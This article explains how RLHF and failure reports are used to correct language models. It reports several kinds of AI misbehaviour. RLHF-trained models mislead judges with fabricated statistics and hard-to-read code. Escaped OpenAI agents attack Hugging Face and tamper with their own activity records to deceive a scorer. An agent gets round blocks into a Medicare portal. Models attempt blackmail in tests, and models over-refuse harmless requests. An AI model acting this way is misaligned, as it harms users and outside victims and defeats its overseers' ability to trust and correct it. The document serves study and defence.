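# Correcting AI models with human feedback and reported failures

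## How human feedback trains a model, and how failures enter the process

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, use it to help turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it to correct a model after its release, by collecting records of its misbehaviour and changing the training data or the reward before they train the next version. Researchers disagree about whether training on reported examples changes the tendency that produced them or only the model's behaviour on similar inputs.

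### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining. A neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, processes a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) more accurately. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. If someone types "How do I kill a program that has frozen?", a base model may well continue with three more questions from a help forum, because such text often continues that way. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model added George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an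 executive order on faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties.

Developers call everything after this stage post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired response. In the frozen program example, a labeller might write a short reply that explains Task Manager on Windows and Force Quit on a Mac. The network still learns by predicting the next token, but training now scores only its predictions of the response tokens. After enough such examples, the network answers questions instead of continuing them.

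A demonstration shows one good response, but not which of several plausible responses is better or which ones to avoid. Developers use comparisons to provide that information. They have the fine-tuned model produce two responses to the same prompt, such as a question about how to kill an app. One response explains Force Quit and warns that unsaved work will be lost, while the other declines to help with killing anything. A labeller marks the explanation as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair.

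People cannot compare responses fast enough to guide a whole training run, so developers train a second network to predict which responses people would prefer. This reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to return a single number, or score, for a prompt and a response. Training raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read.

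The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model gives the whole response one score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts. If the reward model scores explanations of Force Quit higher than refusals, refusals of this prompt become rare.

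A failure can enter at any of these stages. Labellers told to be strict about violence may prefer refusals whenever a prompt sounds violent, and the reward model may then learn the crude rule that "kill" calls for a refusal. Lambert reproduces a reply of the kind that early RLHF models gave in 2023. Asked how to kill a Linux process, the model declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal.

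### What the policy maximises

The reinforcement learning step has an exact target. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the reward, π for the policy, and π₀ for the model from which the step starts, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, the average score over the training prompts and the responses that π gives to them. KL( π ‖ π₀ ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It equals the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often gives responses that the starting model would almost never have given. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how much the reward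 must increase to justify a given amount of movement.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and its errors matter more the harder the policy is trained against it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a separate reward model on each, then trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was an artefact of that reward model.

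A small calculation shows what β does. Lambert derives the form of the policy that maximises the objective exactly:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Imagine that the starting model has only two responses to the frozen-program prompt, refusing 80% of the time and explaining 20% of the time, and that the reward is 0 for the refusal and 1 for the explanation. With β = 1, the best policy explains about 40% of the time. With β = 0.25, it explains about 93% of the time. The refusal never disappears altogether, because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities and never erases them. For the same reason, a good response that the starting model practically never gives needs a very high reward before it becomes common. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but the formula makes clear how much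 the outcome owes to the model that went in.

Developers differ on how strong the penalty should be. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have dropped it. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied a KL penalty at every token, but their models still got worse on several public language benchmarks. They greatly reduced these declines by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text well.

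### Several rewards at once

In the early systems, r came from one reward model. Developers now combine many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes how it trains its models. OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with rewards from various sources. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. According to the company, the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

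In the simplest arrangement, r is a weighted sum of such signals. A developer who adds a signal to fix one failure reduces the relative influence of every other signal, including those that were limiting other failures.

Some of the signals still rest on human comparisons, while others come from models that grade responses against written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list. More recent work gives each prompt its own checklist, or rubric. Lambert shows one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts. The response must name exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and a grading model checks it item by item. Much of the appeal of using models is that they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label at a dollar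 or more, and that of a model's label at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Averaging over many labels reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a grading model's bias, which skews the whole dataset in the same direction.

For some tasks, a program can check the outcome, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Lambert calls training on such outcomes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the final stage of training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, its developers combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. A script can check little in a model's advice about a frozen program. If the model operated the computer itself, a script could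 test whether the frozen program had closed, but not whether the user had lost an afternoon's work.

### From game clips to weekly retraining

The method predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward function from their choices while the agent learned to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula. Contractors kept comparing clips during training, and their feedback on the agent's current behaviour stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

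Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to a general assistant, InstructGPT, built from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors labelled the data. The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, many of them from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The team noted that a developer could repeat the reward-model and reinforcement-learning steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the best current policy each time, though most of their own comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

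Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. To rule out the effect of having more data, they also trained two policies on datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one of which came partly from the newer models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the newer data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the field, explains that the reward model needs retraining because its data came from an earlier, weaker model, so its scores drift away from human preferences as the policy improves. The survey also calls the procedure expensive and slow. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same cycle for agents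 in a simulated world, though its test covered only two rounds on one task, building towers.

Anthropic's weekly data contained 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. None came from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, although the team had earlier gathered tens of thousands of red-team comparisons. So the first regular retraining on fresh feedback improved ordinary answers but was not aimed at particular failures.

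### The correction loop

To pursue them, a developer has to learn about failures, retrain the model, and check that the failures are gone. This work has seven steps, which overlap in practice.

1. Report: a user, a tester, an automated search or an outside victim produces a record that the model misbehaved. Any such record is a failure report.
2. Triage: staff set aside duplicates and complaints about correct behaviour, and decide which of the remaining reports matter most.
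3. Diagnosis: engineers look for the cause, which may lie in the demonstrations, the preference pairs, the reward, or the instructions that surround the model.
4. New data or reward: they write better demonstrations, collect new preference pairs, or add, remove or reweight a reward signal.
5. Retraining: they train the policy again, and often the reward model before it.
6. Testing: they check the reported failure and look for damage elsewhere. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and trials with a small number of users.
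7. Release: the new version reaches the public, whose experience supplies the next reports.

Bai and colleagues found that their early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They traced this fault to how they had collected data. Their red-teaming crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the policy learned what to avoid but very little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like, and a bare refusal already scored well. The team responded by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and considered the problem partly resolved.

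An answer that sends a mildly irritated user to a therapist is one failure. Its failure class is the set of all failures with the same cause, which here included exaggerated replies to almost any sensitive question. The same distinction applies to a refusal that Lambert recounts from later in 2023, when a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a Linux server, and the model apologised and declined. If a developer trained such a model only on questions about killing processes, it would answer those questions properly but might still refuse to tell a photographer how to shoot a wedding.

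How similar two failures look is a poor guide to whether they belong to the same class. One refusal may come from the preference data and a similar one from an instruction to be cautious. Failures that look unrelated may also share a cause. Lambert lists empty hedging, over-apologising and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests) together as signs of too much optimisation against an imperfect reward. He also regards it as an open question which training errors produce which of these symptoms. A developer who receives a report therefore has one example of a failure and at best a guess about its class.

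Developers can also respond to failures without retraining, by changing the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message, or by adding a filter such as Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and responses. These measures take effect quickly and are easy to reverse. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap before it restored the earlier version of the model. Both retraining and these measures count as patches if they target particular reported failures, but only retraining alters the weights. A model with a new system prompt or filter keeps its old tendencies, which can reappear wherever the same weights run without that protection. Retraining puts the fix in the weights themselves, but it can also change behaviour that nobody had complained about, as Ouyang and colleagues found on their benchmarks.

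## Which failures get reported and which do not

Developers can correct only the failures they learn about, and those are a skewed sample. A user may complain about an insulting answer within a minute but never find out that a plausible one was false. If developers repair whatever draws the most complaints, they can spend months on small irritations while a more serious fault continues.

### How reporting skews the ranking

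The expected number of reports of any type of failure is a product:

reports = occurrences × chance of noticing × chance of reporting once noticed

A hypothetical chatbot has two faults. It rudely refuses a harmless request 1,000 times a day, and it cites a nonexistent article 10,000 times a day. About 90% of users notice a rude refusal, but only 5% look up a false citation and discover the error. In both cases, 2% of those who notice send a report. The refusals produce 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 18 reports a day, and the false citations produce 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10. The refusals get more reports, although the false citations are ten times as common and can do more damage, for instance to a lawyer who puts one in a court filing.

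A developer who knew the two chances could correct the distortion by dividing, since 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.02) gives the 10,000 occurrences. In practice the developer has only the report counts, 18 and 10. One remedy is to have experts check a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained. If the chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, a sample of 5,000 should contain about five false citations. It would probably contain no rude refusals, so this method is useful mainly for common failures.

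Report counts can also mislead developers about progress. Suppose the next version invents as many citations but gives them more convincing titles, so that 3% of users catch them instead of 5%. Reports would fall from 10 a day to 6, and a developer who relied on complaints would wrongly conclude that the problem had shrunk by 40%.

Some failures are also more likely to be reported than others. For example, a user who has talked a model into giving forbidden instructions has got what they wanted and has good reason not to report it.

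### What each source can see

Developers learn of failures from several sources besides ordinary users. They pay testers to try assigned topics. Some run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of specified kinds of flaw. Developers also run automated audits, in which programs send a model thousands of prompts and a second model grades the responses. People or organisations that were not using the model sometimes report damage it has done to them.

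| Source | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings buttons | Reactions to real requests, in large numbers | The reason for the reaction, and errors that the user believes |
| Written complaints | What the user thinks went wrong, and sometimes what it cost | Faults too small to write about, and failures the user wanted |
| Later turns in a chat | Corrections and repeated requests from users who never press a button | Users who leave after one bad answer |
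| Paid testers | Dangerous or specialised topics, checked on purpose | Situations that nobody thought to assign, and errors that take longer to find than the time allowed |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that take skill and persistence to find | Anything outside the rules of the programme, and diffuse faults such as mild flattery |
| Automated audits | The same large set of prompts on every version | Failures that the prompts do not provoke or the grading model does not recognise |
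| Third parties | Harm to people who never used the model | Harm that they do not detect or cannot trace to a model |

Paid testers and bounty hunters report nearly every failure they find, because they earn nothing by staying silent. However, their reports give almost no information about how often failures occur. A tester who finds twelve ways to extract a dangerous recipe has shown that the failure is possible, but the count is unrelated to how many users will ever see it. Ratings come from real use but don't identify the failure. A thumbs-down on a long answer might refer to a wrong date, a patronising tone or a slow connection, and some users rate falsely or maliciously.

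### Complaints inside the conversation

Few users press a rating button, but many react to a bad answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot service whose users shared their logs in exchange for access. The team read 109 conversations and labelled every user turn after the first. They counted a turn as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out that the answer was wrong, corrected it, or asked for something it had left out. This definition includes requests that users would probably not call complaints, such as asking the model to label the y-axis of a plot.

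Feedback was common. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second turns contained some, and so did 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS chats, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Praise was rare. These shares probably overstate how often users react, because every conversation in the sample had at least two user turns, which excludes everyone who gave up after one answer. The LMSYS chats also came from an earlier study's collection of labelled feedback.

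Nobody can read millions of conversations, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback automatically. Of the turns it flagged in complete conversations, 61% contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the turns that did. A newer model might do better, but the task involves some judgement. Two human annotators scored 0.70 for agreement on whether a turn contained feedback at all, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

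Prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of success would have rewarded these responses.

The team then tested whether complaints make good training data. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had given negative feedback, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on those answers. For comparison, they did the same with 20,000 random conversations. If users tend to complain where a model is weak, the first set should have helped more. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Vicuna did better with the complaint set, but Mistral did slightly better with the random set. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder,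 the random set produced higher scores in all four comparisons. Three of those gaps were small enough to be noise, while the fourth was 56.2 points against 51.7.

Liu and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint so its new answer could address it. With the WildChat data, this raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it scored before any of this training. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. A simpler method, which made praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

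Most of the improvement in these experiments came from the stronger model that wrote the new answers. Knowing where users had complained added little, at least for models of this size. A complaint shows where something went wrong, but the user often wanted something specific to that conversation, so training a model on thousands of such requests doesn't necessarily make it better at other users' tasks.

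### Errors that people accept

Ratings, complaints and later turns all depend on a user recognising the failure, and training can make that harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The team trained models with 7 billion weights by RLHF, then paid people to judge responses from before and after training without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

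After RLHF, the judges approved more responses, but the responses were hardly more often correct.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted before RLHF | Wrong responses accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
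| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In terms of the selection model, RLHF lowered the chance that an error is noticed. In the first row, the share of wrong responses that judges caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. If the model made as many errors as before and users were just as willing to report the ones they noticed, reports would fall by about 41%. This result is a real counterpart to the invented citations with better titles. The judges in this experiment also had more time and more reason to be careful than someone using a chatbot at work.

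The trained models had learned several ways to convince judges. On the reading task, they fabricated statistics that judges believed, while the untrained model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, which the code passed. One such program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and a judge could easily spot its error.

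Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled judges far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small even for 2024, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in current systems. But that cause, a reward that reflects the shortcuts of hurried judges, is present wherever developers train on quick human ratings.

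### Failures that people prefer

Some failures attract praise. Wen and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve of flawed answers that are sycophantic. They add that the 2023 tests on human judges used a model explicitly instructed to deceive, so the tests did not show how a model without such instructions would affect ordinary users.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports newer and larger experiments. They began with an automated audit of 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Another set described harmful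 acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these. That figure covers only the minority of responses that clearly approved or disapproved, because the grading model could not reliably classify vaguer ones.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to return to it. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot also left participants about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Many participants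 described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they had noticed no failure to report.

In its live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (preprint, 2025) compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have been marking the second chatbot down for its harshness rather than rewarding the first for its flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. All the participants lived in the United States, and attitudes to blunt advice may differ elsewhere.

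A gentler critic might have narrowed the gap, but its direction would still matter to anyone who collects ratings. The false citation in the invented example drew too few complaints, whereas a sycophantic answer adds to the count of satisfied users, so a developer who sorts responses by rating will find it among the successes. Cheng and colleagues caught sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, because their audit compared the models' answers with an outside verdict rather than asking users whether they were pleased.

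### Estimating the types not yet seen

A developer with a pile of reports may want to know how many kinds of failure are still missing from it. Statisticians have a partial answer in the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all reports

If staff sort 500 reports into 60 types, and 25 of these types have only one report each, the estimated share of future reports that will be of a new type is 25 ÷ 500, or 5%. If staff set aside one of the 500 reports at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other 499 is 25 in 500, because only 25 reports are the sole example of their type. The next report to arrive is in much the same position as the one set aside. The estimate does not give the number of new types, since the 5% could consist of one moderately common failure or fifty rare ones.

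The estimate assumes that reports arrive independently. If a viral screenshot brings in another 500 reports of one familiar failure, the calculation becomes 25 ÷ 1,000 and the estimate halves, although nobody has learned anything about the other types. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the reports. A team that files every oddly worded complaint as its own type will have more types with a single report than a team that files by suspected cause.

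The larger difficulty is that the formula describes reports, and the mix of failures behind them may be quite different. Suppose known types of failure have the same overall chance of being reported as the rude refusal (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018), and unseen types have the same chance as the false citation (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). Of the next 100 reports, 95 concern known types and represent about 5,300 occurrences. The other five concern previously unseen types and represent 5,000 occurrences, almost half of all failures.

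If no one can notice a failure, or the people who notice it have no one to tell, the failure adds nothing to either number in the formula, even when the same users send ten times as many reports.

### When no user is there to complain

A chatbot usually fails in front of the person who asked the question, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands, browsing websites and using other tools) can harm people who have never used it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how every reporting channel that relies on users can miss such a failure.

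On 16 July, Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring had detected the attack. Staff used AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack. They informed law enforcement and the public but could not inform the model's developer, because they did not know which model the agents ran on.

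The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Their attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) sets out how long OpenAI took to realise that the agents were its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. An internal alert about unusual activity followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility the next day. It later conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said in an August talk that it discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face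 had already revoked them.

The selection model needs a fourth factor for cases like this: the chance that a report reaches the developer whose model caused the damage. Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it within days, but for several more days OpenAI learned nothing about its own model from the report.

A developer can try to replace missing user reports with its own logs, but agents can interfere with those too. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they found the agents had put much of their effort into deceiving the test's automatic scorer, including a large project to tamper with records of their own actions. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but this doesn't cover any it has not observed.

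The incident also led to an ordinary report of over-refusal. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety measures blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and told the providers about the problem. The providers learned of this failure because the customer was an expert with an urgent need and a reason to follow it up.

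In Australia, too, the victim did not detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that he said the agent had found a way around the blocks it met, and that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed.

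Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post compiling press reports and company statements, gives the most detailed dates. It puts the access on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, when staff reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face incident. The failure had therefore gone unreported for about two months, until another victim's report gave OpenAI a reason to search. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The company has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

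Software companies have long had procedures for reports from outsiders. A company publishes a contact address for security flaws, sets deadlines for a reply and a repair, and promises not to sue people who test its products in good faith. The same procedures suit an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a known AI model, and the promise not to sue is especially useful because probing a commercial model may break its terms of use. These procedures would not have been enough for Hugging Face in mid-July, because it could not tell which developer to contact. A victim in that position needs a shared contact point that passes the report to every developer whose model could be responsible. Each developer then has to search its own logs.

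The Medicare case calls for a way to report failures from the AI company to the affected agency, because OpenAI had facts that the agency lacked. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity body, four days later.

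## Finding the cause and choosing where to repair

One symptom can have several causes, and each cause needs a different repair. If the developer who receives a failure report immediately writes corrected examples and retrains, that can waste a training run or even do damage.

When users complain that a coding assistant's answers are too long, the right repair depends on the cause. The reward model may score long answers higher whatever they contain, and it then needs preference pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred. The demonstrations may be long-winded and need cutting or rewriting. The training data may include plenty of essays but none of the brief progress notes that programmers want, so a developer has to add some. Anthropic partly attributed its models' blackmail attempts in staged tests to a gap of this kind in the training data. Or the system prompt may contain an instruction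 to be thorough, which an engineer can delete in a minute. If the developer retrains the model when the prompt is at fault, the model learns to be brief despite an instruction to be thorough, and it will then be too curt in every other product that runs on the same weights.

To narrow the search quickly, engineers can run the model without its system prompt and see whether the failure disappears. They can also test the versions saved after each stage of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of the open models OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A failure that first appears after supervised fine-tuning suggests a problem with the demonstrations, although an earlier stage may have made the model prone to it.

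Engineers can test a suspected cause in two other ways. They can check whether a reward gives higher scores to responses that contain the failure. They can also perform an ablation, in which they remove one component, such as a reward signal or a line of the prompt, and measure what changes.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen several "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples that users reported, including "because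 ovens are filthy little goblins". No evaluation score had dropped, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. One setting, Nerdy, added a system prompt instructing ChatGPT to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5).

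If the model had merely picked up an internet trend, its mentions of goblins should have been more evenly spread. The Nerdy prompt explained some of the concentration, since it invited whimsical language. But the mentions had also become more common from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training was amplifying them.

To find out, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each dataset, the comparison amounts to a subtraction:

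uplift = average reward of outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" − average reward of outputs without them

Both groups answered the same problems. Otherwise, a dataset full of fantasy stories might have produced a high uplift simply because stories contain more goblins and happened to score well. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets.

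This is good evidence that the reward favoured responses with creatures in them. It is weaker evidence that the words themselves raised the score, because a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. A stricter test would change only the word "goblin" to "nuisance" and score the response again. OpenAI's account includes no such test. The 76.2% is also only the share of datasets in which creatures had an advantage, and doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

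### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6% of responses, mentions without it might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06%. In Lambert's formula for the best policy, a reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so one would expect roughly this pattern if OpenAI had rewarded goblins everywhere.

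The company also describes a second way that training reinforced the tic. The model's rewarded outputs contained the tic, and some of its outputs were later used as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Each round of training on them made the model more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

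Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, took the goblins as a starting point for experiments on when such habits spread. They fine-tuned 120 small models, each under one of 15 system prompts and on one of four habits, such as including the word "goblin" in every answer, then tested them under other prompts. Habits tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activity close to its state with no special instructions. The correlation between distance from that state and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

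Their two-stage experiment is closer to OpenAI's second route. A model trained on goblin examples under one of three special prompts used the word much more under that prompt than under others, with an average gap of 63.5 percentage points. If the model had first learned the habit without any system prompt, the gap shrank to 4.8 points, so the habit appeared almost regardless of the prompt. General fine-tuning data that mentions goblins could have a similar effect. The comparison is loose because these models had only four or eight billion weights and every training example contained the word. OpenAI's model was much larger, and its reward only nudged it towards using the word.

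Neither route explains where the first mentions of goblins came from. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the habit for at least a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may have begun before GPT-5.1. The Nerdy reward probably amplified a habit the model already had.

### Why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This step alone, with no change to the weights, would have reduced mentions by about 66% if GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic resembled ChatGPT's as a whole and former Nerdy users received ordinary responses instead. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

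These last two repairs affect only models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's built-in prompt telling the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice.

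Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a trained habit can survive such an instruction. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When they then added a system prompt telling it to refuse these requests, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who want it to mention the creatures again.

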